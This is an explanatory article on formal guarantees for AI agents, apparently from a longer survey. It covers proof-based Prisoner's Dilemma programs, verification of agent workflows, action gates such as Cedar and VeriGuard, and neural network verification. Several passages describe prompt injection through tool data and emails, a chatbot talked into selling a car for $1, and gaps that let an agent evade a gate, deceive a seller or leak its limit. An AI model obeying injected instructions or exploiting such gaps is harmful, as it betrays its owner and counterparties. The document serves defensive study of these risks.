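Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. In each of the nine pairings, if the required proof fits into the budget, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether S can do this the bounded consistency problem, and they believe it is open.

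Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Pudlák also proved that a number of symbols polynomial in n is enough in Peano Arithmetic. For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports that the upper bound improves to a constant times n in a particular style of proof.

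None of these bounds decides the nine pairings. A proof of 2n symbols would satisfy both the lower and the upper bound, but it would be twice as long as the budget allows. Since a factor of 2 matters, the answer may depend on how one counts symbols.

PrudentBot's second check, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, has the same problem. The unbounded version avoids it by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded version that runs both checks in S, with a limit of k symbols each. This version cooperates with DupocBot and with copies of itself if proofs of failed searches fit within the limit, and otherwise defects against both.

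A larger budget for the second check might solve the problem when both sides use the same proof system. If the opponent searches in a stronger system, the budget needed could be far larger. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T plus the axiom "T is consistent". PA+1 extends PA in this way.

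### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used the outcomes to study a game in which each player chooses one of eight programs. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
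- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent's own action.

In the table, C stands for "cooperates" and D for "defects", with the row program's action first. The outcomes hold for all large k. An asterisk marks an outcome that assumes proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, both programs cooperate in those cells.

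| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CC |
| **Defect** | DC | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| **TitForTat** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC |
| **DBot** | DC | CD | CD | DD | CD | CD | CD* | CC |
| **OBot** | CC | DD | DC | DC | DD | DC | DD | DD |
| **EBot** | DC | DD | CD | DC | CD | CC | CD* | CC |
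| **Dupoc** | CC | DD | CC | DC* | DD | DC* | CC | DC |
| **Cupod** | CC | DD | CC | CC | DD | CC | CD | DD |

With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, the equilibria fall into three groups:

- Both players always cooperate and score 2. They choose DupocBot, either alone or at random together with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
- Both players cooperate in 11 of 18 games on average, and each scores 1.5. Each chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6.
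- Both players always defect and score 0, using DefectBot alone or mixed with OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. It is needed to keep defection from scoring higher than cooperation. Suppose one player chooses CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3. A DefectBot then scores 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as cooperating. If DupocBot were any less likely in this mixture, DefectBot would average more than 2.

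Since defection is also an equilibrium, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived as well.

Removing CupodBot from the library made no difference to these results. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, even with DefectBot, so its presence helps DefectBot against DupocBot. Adding two more proof-based programs returned the share to 100%, and one of them, CIMCIC, survived alongside DupocBot every time. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. If proofs of failed searches do fit into the budget,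 95.9% of populations in the original library reach full cooperation, and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear.

All these libraries share the same seven programs, though, and an equilibrium here means only that no player gains by switching to another of the seven. A different program could compare texts directly, defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with everyone else. Against the mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot above, it would score 3 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, or about 2.67 on average. If players could choose this program, the mixture would no longer be an equilibrium.

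The equilibrium in which both players choose only DupocBot doesn't depend on the list. To score more than 2 against DupocBot, a program would have to defect while DupocBot cooperates, and no program can do that.

### Why nobody runs the agents

The programs' own search for proofs is finite but far too long to carry out, so people and AI agents proved in Lean what the programs would do. Duclaux and colleagues obtained all the proof-based outcomes this way.

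The search routine in Critch and colleagues' paper tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of length 20. A computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 10²³ years to try them all, and a proof of anything useful about another program would be longer than 20 characters.

Trying likely proofs first would help when a proof exists. Critch and colleagues point out that two DupocBots would finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they tried was the proof that they cooperate. They conjecture that DupocBots with a good search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and list building them as an open problem.

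A better search order doesn't shorten the search when there is no proof to find. A program could stop early if it proves that its opponent defects. It could also give up after a time limit, which keeps it unexploitable but may make it miss a proof that exists. The theorems about DupocBot assume that it finds every proof within its budget, so someone would have to prove separately that the faster search finds the right one.

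Nobody knows how large k has to be, either. The Lean proof shows that a threshold exists without calculating it. Under the degree-16 bound, verifying a proof of log₂ k symbols could take as many as (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols, in which case k would have to be above roughly 3 × 10³² for the verification to fit into the budget. The true threshold may be far smaller, since 16 is only the degree that Duclaux and colleagues managed to prove. In September 2026, Levine listed finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggested starting with two simple agents in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

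A buyer and a seller who gave their delivery decisions to DupocBots would therefore have a theorem that the payment and the goods will be sent, but no practical way to run the programs. Each program must still find a proof in S that the other cooperates, and the Lean theorem doesn't shorten that search because it shows that such a proof exists without producing it.

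## Proofs about agent programs, workflows and single actions

DupocBots are too slow to run, so a buying agent in actual use decides another way, such as by following rules that a programmer wrote or calling a language model at each step. A proof about such an agent can cover its whole program, the plan it follows, or a single action just before it takes effect. These three kinds of proof give the agent's owner very different guarantees.

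### Rule-based agents with beliefs and goals

Long before language models, researchers built agents from explicit beliefs, goals and rules for choosing actions. For example, a buying agent might have the goal of owning an item, the belief that the seller is asking for 66, and the rule "if you have this goal and believe that the price is at most 100, accept". All of this is ordinary program text, so a proof can cover how the agent decides.

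GOAL is a programming language for such agents, and de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, gave it a logic for proving what its programs do. Jensen, in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, translated the program of an agent that collects coloured blocks into such a logic and proved one correctness property of it. In the first step of the proof, the agent believes that it is in room 0 with empty hands and that a certain red block is in room 1, and its goal is to collect a red block. The claim is that the agent will eventually believe it is in room 1, with its other beliefs and its goal unchanged.

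To prove this, Jensen has to show that the action "go to room 1" produces the new state, and that no other action the agent could take first makes the starting conditions false. The conclusion is a liveness property, so it holds only if the agent eventually makes the move.

Proofs in a special-purpose logic are only as reliable as the person or tool that checks them. Jensen's *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* therefore proposed embedding GOAL's logic in Isabelle, so that Isabelle's kernel checks every step. Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* continued the work. The scale is small. The step above concerns one agent, two rooms and one block, and it needs a separate argument for each action.

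Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a model checker for rule-based agents, avoids the handwritten proofs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains how it runs the agent's program on a special Java virtual machine that records points to return to, so the tool can go back and try every other way the run could have continued. The properties combine "always" and "eventually" with statements about what the agent believes, intends or does. One example, from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), is that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination. AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, and doesn't slow the agent down because the check happens beforehand.

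Like other model checkers, AJPF scales poorly with the number of states, though according to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), it detects states it has already visited, which leaves fewer to explore. People have still used it on more than toy problems, for example in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), AJPF checked only the decision-making part of a simulated Mars rover, because AJPF's language can only express properties of the agent itself. The project used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for the interface between the agent and its environment, and a third tool for the code that carries out the agent's actions.

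For a rule-based buyer, either method could prove that in every run, the buyer accepts a price only if it believes the price is at most 100. This constrains the buyer's behaviour, but it keeps the buyer within its owner's limit only if that belief is correct. If the code that reads the seller's message stores 66 when the seller wrote 660, the buyer can accept a price above the limit and the theorem still holds. A rule-based buyer also needs messages in a form its programmer foresaw, which is a good reason to use a language model instead.

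### The workflow of a language-model agent

Proofs about a language model's weights are a separate and much harder matter. But many language-model agents follow a workflow, an explicit graph of steps, and a proof assistant can reason about the graph. A workflow for the buyer might have three steps:

1. Read the seller's message and save the asking price.
2. Choose an offer, given the asking price and the owner's limit.
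3. Write a reply that contains the offer.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library that checks workflows in three layers. Each step in these workflows consists of a plain-language instruction and a list of the variables it reads and writes.

The bottom layer checks the graph much as a compiler checks a program. Every step must be reachable, every connection must lead somewhere, and a step may read only variables that the workflow received at the start or that an earlier step wrote. In one faulty workflow, four searches ran in parallel and a later step was supposed to merge their results. Nothing passed the results out of the parallel branches, so it had nothing to read.

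The middle layer adds preconditions and postconditions. For step 2 of the buyer's workflow, the precondition might be that the asking price is a number and the limit is available. The postcondition might be that the offer is a number no higher than the limit. A language model writes these conditions from the plain-language instructions. Lean then checks that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps established.

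Some conditions concern information that isn't in any variable. Wang and colleagues found a software workflow whose instructions kept referring to earlier findings, even though no step had access to the earlier conversation. In another workflow, the model judged the options of a multiple-choice question one at a time with its earlier judgments still in the conversation, so the first judgment could influence the rest.

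This layer relies on an assumption called *LLMExec*. For every step *s* and every state Π that satisfies the step's preconditions, pre(*s*), the model can produce from Π a state Π′ that satisfies the step's postconditions, post(*s*).

With this assumption, the buyer's workflow passes, including the condition that the offer never exceeds the limit. But nobody has shown that the model respects the limit. That is a premise here, whereas the Lean theorem proved it for the simple buyer. The workflow would also pass if the postcondition of step 3 were "the seller has agreed to 70", which no buyer can ensure.

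The word "can" makes the assumption even weaker, because a model that stays within the limit in one run out of a hundred satisfies it. Even if each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step workflow succeeds only about 60% of the time. Lean proves that the plan is consistent, meaning that if every step does its job, the next step has what it needs. Wang and colleagues don't claim more than this, and they add that a workflow that fails the check may still produce correct answers.

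The top layer checks whether each step's postconditions held in an actual run and identifies the step that went wrong. The workflows in the experiments had 1,460 conditions, of which Lean or an ordinary program could check 1,302. A language model has to judge the other 158, such as whether a run contains enough evidence that a software fix is complete. This layer would detect that the buyer had offered 150, but by then the seller might already have the offer.

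### Do consistent workflows work better?

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two tasks. For each task, they randomly picked three workflows that passed the middle layer and three that failed it. Five language models ran them on 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software faults, and on 100 multiple-choice questions about recent AI papers. The table shows the share of problems solved.

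| Model | Software, passing | Software, failing | Papers, passing | Papers, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 50.7% | 37.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 46.0% | 36.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0% | 32.7% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3% | 38.0% | 42.0% | 36.7% |
| **Average** | 58.3% | 43.5% | 36.6% | 27.5% |

On average, the passing workflows solved 14.80 percentage points more of the software problems (95% confidence interval 10.00 to 19.60) and 9.07 points more of the paper questions (5.66 to 13.07). But each group had only three workflows. Even if the check were unrelated to quality, the three passing workflows would be the best three of the six one time in 20.

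The repairs are better evidence, because they change one workflow and leave the rest alone. Wang and colleagues had used Lean to find that the steps in the software workflow lacked access to the conversation. After they added that access, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the problems instead of 52%, and GLM-5 solved 60% instead of 48%. A similar repair to a workflow for paper questions raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%.

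A language model also doesn't seem to be a simple substitute for Lean. When GPT-5.5 rated the software workflows from similar descriptions, it gave the failing ones a higher average score than the passing ones (5.7 against 3.3). On the paper questions, though, its ratings largely agreed with Lean's results.

The conditions come from a language model, so they could be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors, or 2.47%. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed.

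They also built LeanEvolve, a tool that uses the top layer to find the faulty step in a failed run, has a language model rewrite it, and tries the same problem again. It solved a further 7.47% of the software problems on average. Some of that gain must come from having another attempt with the test results available, and 2.40 points of it depend on an extra mode in which the model rewrites the workflow without Lean. In a fairer comparison, on 20 paper questions that the agents had first got wrong, rewriting with Lean's diagnosis solved about 7 points more than rewriting without it.

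None of these tasks has an opponent, whereas a seller may try to make the buyer's steps fail. If a workflow passes, the buyer's owner knows that the limit will be available when the step that chooses an offer runs, but what that step does with the limit still depends on the model.

### Action gates

The outer `min 100` in the buyer's code caps the result at 100 whatever number the model outputs. An action gate extends this idea to everything an agent does by allowing each proposed action only if it satisfies a formal rule.

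Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a general version in Dafny. They treat the model as a procedure that may return any action, and prove that the software around it lets out only permitted effects. One part of the proof shows that an abstract description of the software never breaks the rule, whatever sequence of actions the model proposes. The other part matches every step of the detailed model of the software to a step of the abstract description. Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents.

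Because the theorem assumes nothing about the model, it still holds if the model is upgraded, the prompt is edited, or a seller's messages take control of the model. Wang and colleagues' results are not guaranteed to hold after such changes. But Moon and Varshney must assume that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified software. If the buying agent can also open a browser where its owner's credit card is saved, it can spend money without the gate checking the purchase.

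The best-known gate backed by a proof assistant uses Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed Cedar for ordinary software and now also uses it for agents. Since March 2026, AWS customers have been able to attach Cedar rules to a gateway between an agent and its tools, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. It also gives the agent a list of tools that leaves out any the agent could never use, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

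Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe where Lean comes in. They wrote a model of Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and 5,714 lines of proofs about it. Among other things, they proved that:

- a request fails if any "forbid" rule applies to it
- a request succeeds only if some "permit" rule applies to it
- the order of the rules makes no difference
- Cedar always reaches a decision.

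The proofs don't cover the program that makes the decisions in practice, which is a separate one with about 15,700 lines of Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly but judged the tools not ready. Instead, they test it every day by feeding millions of random inputs to both the Rust program and the model and comparing the answers. Work on the proofs turned up 4 bugs, and testing turned up another 21. According to a page on Lean's website, AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar unless the model, the proofs and the tests are all up to date.

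The Lean theorems therefore don't show that an agent is safe. They show how Cedar applies rules, whether or not those rules are sensible. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, says the scariest failures are those in which an agent is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended". His claim that formal verification eliminates this risk is too strong, because no tool can compare a rule with an intention that nobody has written down.

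A separate analysis tool catches some mistakes by translating the rules into logical formulas and using a solver to find rules that allow everything, allow nothing or cancel each other out. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for them. Because forbidding rules override permitting ones, these customers never get a refund.

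### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the buyer's owner sets a limit of 100 and has banned a supplier called Shoddy Ltd. In Cedar, the rules could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Buy", resource)
when { context.input.price <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Buy", resource)
when { context.input.seller == "Shoddy Ltd" };
```

A purchase then goes as follows:

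1. A seller called Acme writes that 95 is its final price. The model decides to accept and produces a call to the tool `Buy`, with the price 95 and the seller's name.
2. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the payment service. It adds facts that the model can't change, such as the owner's identity, which comes from a signed token.
3. Cedar evaluates both rules. The "permit" rule applies because 95 is at most 100. The "forbid" rule doesn't apply because Acme isn't Shoddy Ltd.
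4. The gateway passes the call on, and the payment service pays.

If the model proposes 150 instead, no "permit" rule applies, so Cedar denies the request no matter how the seller got the model to propose it.

If a call leaves out the seller's name, the "forbid" rule refers to something that doesn't exist and produces an error. Cedar ignores rules that produce errors, so only the "permit" rule is left and the purchase goes through. To prevent this, Cedar has a validator that compares the rules with a description of the tool and rejects any that could cause such errors. Disselkoen and colleagues proved in Lean that their model of the validator catches all type errors of this kind, provided that the requests match the description. This was their hardest proof, and all 4 of the bugs they found through proofs were in the validator.

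Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. In tests by Disselkoen and colleagues, the median was 10 microseconds for the Rust program and 6 for the Lean model. These figures exclude the round trip to the gateway, but a language model takes far longer than that trip to write its next message.

### Asking Lean to approve each trade

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using Lean to check every action of a financial agent, whereas Cedar's developers used it once, to prove theorems about all requests. Under the paper's "Lean-Agent Protocol", a compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, the surrounding software generates the mathematical claim that the trade satisfies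 the rule, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean accepts a proof of that claim.

For the purchase at 95, the claim is 95 ≤ 100 and the proof is trivial. No proof exists for the purchase at 150, so the software blocks it. The software also blocks a purchase if a proof exists but it fails to find one, which can happen when the rules are complicated.

Rashie's main application is Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule requires brokers to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or have an obviously mistaken price or size. These checks compare numbers, and ordinary code gives the same answers as a proof in Lean. A proof assistant is more useful for showing that a set of rules has some property for every possible order, as with Cedar.

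Rashie promises decisions within about 5 microseconds, but this figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar. Those tests measured how long a compiled Lean program takes to evaluate a request, which is a different task from finding and checking a proof. Rashie reports no experiment with the protocol itself, so its speed and the number of bad trades it would stop are unknown. Rashie also acknowledges that the translation from English is a weak point. If an attacker gets Aristotle to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

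### Gates that rely on solvers

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a system in which a language model turns a safety request into a short Python function that approves or rejects actions, together with formal conditions the function must meet. Automatically written tests and then Nagini, a solver-based verifier for Python, check the function before anyone uses it. While the agent runs, another language-model call reads each proposed action and fills in the function's inputs, such as the price and the recipient.

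Nagini's proof covers only what happens after these inputs have been filled in. If the model reads a price of 950 as 95, the verified function approves the purchase. The extra call also takes time. Miculicich and colleagues don't report latency in their main results, but Rashie puts the delay from a secondary model call in another guardrail system at 500 milliseconds or more. That is about 50,000 times as long as Cedar takes to evaluate its rules.

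The main experiment used a benchmark of attacks on agents, for example through instructions hidden in the data that a tool returns. Without a defence, about half of the attacks succeeded against three of the four language models, and 64% succeeded against GPT-4.1. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when Miculicich and colleagues just asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. They also report that attacks had already stopped succeeding before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore shows that checking actions works, but it gives little evidence of what the proof contributes.

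VeriGuard interfered less with legitimate work than the simple check did. With Claude Sonnet 4, agents under attack completed 85.1% of their tasks under VeriGuard, 68.3% under the simple check and 89.0% with no defence. They completed 99.8% when there was no attack. The number of tasks an agent loses depends largely on what happens after the gate finds a violation. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 61.7% of its tasks when there was no attack.

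| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Asking for a new plan without blocking anything is risky because the agent may go ahead anyway. On a second benchmark, where some users are not allowed to take certain actions on websites, VeriGuard caught at least 99% of the forbidden actions. Between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

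In *Guardians of the Agents*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes checking an agent's plan before any of it runs. The model first writes a small program containing all the tool calls it plans to make. A verifier then checks the program against the owner's rules, and the program runs only if it passes. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) applies this to a car dealer's chatbot that a customer had persuaded to sell a car for $1. The dealer's rules include a minimum price for each car model. A solver looks for any combination of customer, car and price that the program would accept but the rules forbid. Here it finds a price of $1, so the deal never happens. If no such combination exists, the program obeys the rules in every case.

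In that talk, Meijer rejects Lean as too complicated and prefers simple if-then rules, for which a solver finds proofs automatically. In a later talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer (2026) does use Lean and Dafny, and has agents submit a machine-checkable safety proof with each plan.

Checking a whole plan can rule out harmful combinations of steps. In Meijer's example, an agent summarises its owner's email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. The agent may read and send email, but a rule can forbid any plan in which mailbox contents end up in a message to an outsider. The model also writes the plan before it reads the emails, so the instruction can't add a step.

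Planning ahead is harder in a negotiation, because the buyer has to react to what the seller writes. The plan has to cover the seller's possible replies. Otherwise the model must write a new plan after each message, and the verifier again checks only one move at a time. Meijer notes that nobody has formally measured how planning ahead affects the quality of an agent's work.

Meijer also shows how easily a rule can be too weak. An agent is asked to delete two text files, and the rule requires both to be gone afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies this rule, so the rule should also require all other files to stay unchanged. The buyer's owner has the same problem with the rule "the item arrives, and it cost at most 100", because a buyer can satisfy it while also buying nine other things.

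### What a gate misses

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so its price rule, like the theorem about offers, limits each purchase but not the total. The owner can have the gateway supply the total spent so far and write a rule that limits that total. This works only if the gateway updates the total before it considers the next request. If two requests arrive at the same moment, both may come with a total of 0, and both will pass.

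Rules about proportions have a similar weakness. Under the rule that no trade may exceed 10% of the available capital, an agent can make 20 trades in a row that each spend 10% of what is left. Each trade follows the rule, but together they spend 88% of the capital.

An agent can also leak information by combining permitted actions, such as reading the owner's limit and writing to the seller. A rule like Meijer's could forbid any message that depends on the limit, but this amounts to noninterference. Under such a rule, a buyer that obeys its limit could not buy at any price above 0.

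A rule can restrict who receives a message or how long it is, but it can't check whether the message is true, because that depends on facts outside the call. If the buyer writes "another seller has offered me this for 70" and no such offer exists, the gate still treats the message as a permitted call to a messaging tool. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their method's guarantees. An owner could rule out false stories by limiting the buyer to sending only numbers, but then the buyer couldn't ask for earlier delivery.

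The numbers in a tool call are only what the model wrote. In an AWS example about discounts, the customer's status comes from a signed token, but the size of the order comes from the model. A rule such as `price <= 100` works only if the payment service pays exactly the amount that the gate approved. If the model writes a price of 95 and the service pays whatever is on the seller's invoice, the rule doesn't limit the payment.

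Finally, a gate can block an action but can't make the agent take one. After the buyer and the seller agree on 80, a gate can stop the buyer from paying 81, but it can't make the buyer pay 80. It therefore protects the buyer's owner but not the seller, who still faces the Prisoner's Dilemma over delivery. To protect the seller as well, the owner would have to transfer control of the payment from the model to a program that pays once the goods arrive, and the theorem worth proving would be about that program.

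## Proofs about the trained model itself

An action gate works without anyone understanding the model behind it, but it can't check whether the model's messages are true or what they give away. A guarantee about the messages would have to come from the model's weights. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function *f*, so one can prove theorems about it. They usually have this form:

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

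For an image classifier, *X* might contain every version of a photograph in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. *Y* might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first.

### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Suppose a tiny network turns the seller's asking price *x* into an offer *y*. Its two neurons use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

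*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 60), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 80), *y* = 50 + *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The claim to prove is that the offer never exceeds 100 when the asking price is between 60 and 100. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out a range for each quantity in turn:

1. *x* − 60 lies between 0 and 40, and *x* − 80 lies between −20 and 20.
2. After ReLU, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 40, and *h*₂ between 0 and 20.
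3. *y* is therefore at most 50 + 40 − 0 = 90 and at least 50 + 0 − 20 = 30.

This proves the claim, but the actual offers range only from 50 to 70. The bound of 90 combines *h*₁ = 40, which requires an asking price of 100, with *h*₂ = 0, which requires an asking price of at most 80. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same price.

The error grows with depth. Suppose the next layer holds two copies of the offer, *p* and *q*, and each further layer replaces them with ReLU(2*p* − *q*) and ReLU(2*q* − *p*). Since *p* and *q* are equal, these layers change nothing. But the interval method starts with a range of 30 to 90 for each copy, and after one such layer the range is 0 to 150. The method can no longer prove that offers stay within the price limit, although no offer exceeds 70. After ten layers, the upper bound is 76,800.

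Better methods keep formulas instead of plain ranges and split the problem into cases. If *x* is at most 80, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x* − 10, which is at most 70. If *x* is above 80, *y* = 50 + (*x* − 60) − (*x* − 80) = 70. The exact maximum is therefore 70. With 300 neurons that could each be on or off, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 10⁹⁰), so practical tools try to rule out large groups of cases at once.

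### What automatic verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many problems such tools solved. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

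The networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice to turn |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the class |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values don't change the class |

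VGG16 accounts for only 18 of the 3,373 problems, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about networks of that size. The largest language models have trillions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as VGG16. The transformers are closer to language models in design, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes them as having only two or three layers, cut down to make verification feasible.

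Besides being limited by network size, proofs may cover only some of the inputs a network labels correctly. One classifier in the 2026 competition, trained to resist small changes to its input, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the label is right and stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For another 6.6%, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

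The competition's new specification format can also express properties that compare several runs of the same network. Secrecy is one such property, so these tools could check, at least for small networks, whether changing a secret input ever changes the output.

### Checking a verifier's answer in a proof assistant

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the competition's fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but an answer of "no counterexample exists" is harder to check, and the organisers eventually want to require a proof with it.

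Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, can produce such proofs. For each case, its certificate lists which inequalities to add, and in what multiples, to reach a contradiction. In the two-neuron example, suppose the claim is that an offer above 80 is possible. In the case where *x* is above 80, adding up the network's equations gives *y* = 70, which contradicts the claim. A checker only has to do the sums and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. Researchers wrote such a checker in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it correct there.

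Vehicle is a specification language that connects a network to the program around it. The user specifies what the network must do, and Vehicle translates the specification into queries for Marabou. It also exports the specification to the proof assistant Agda, where it can serve as a lemma in a proof about the whole system. One such proof shows that a simulated car with a neural controller stays on the road in a crosswind. Agda doesn't recheck Marabou's result here, so Marabou remains in the trusted base.

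A certificate can be correct but apply to the wrong network. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that engineers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change details such as how the network pads its input. Their Lean library uses one definition of the network both to run it and to prove things about it. Outside tools may supply the bounds, but Lean checks them against that definition. The fast code for graphics processors remains unverified, and George and colleagues explicitly mark it as outside what they verify.

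Rounding also causes trouble, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while real networks round at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. TorchLean can interpret a network with either exact or rounded numbers, which lets a proof account for the difference.

### Compact proofs

General-purpose verifiers don't use an understanding of why a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an understanding could shorten a proof. They studied small one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. The theorem to prove is a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

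The most direct proof runs the model on every input. If the model reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. If researchers discover that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check, for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, whether the larger one gets more attention, and calculate a limit on how much the other numbers can disturb the result. This takes far less computation, but the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the researchers' explanation leaves out, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the model really has.

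Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the tightness of a bound can be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance.

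The main obstacle was noise in the weights, meaning small irregular differences between the actual weights and the pattern that the explanation describes. These differences may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that can't show this must add up their worst cases, and the total grows with each step, much like the interval bounds above. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead. Such estimates might work for measuring accuracy, but they would not protect a buyer from a seller who searches for untypical messages. Even a proof that the model is at least 99% accurate would allow errors in up to 1% of cases, and the seller could look for those.

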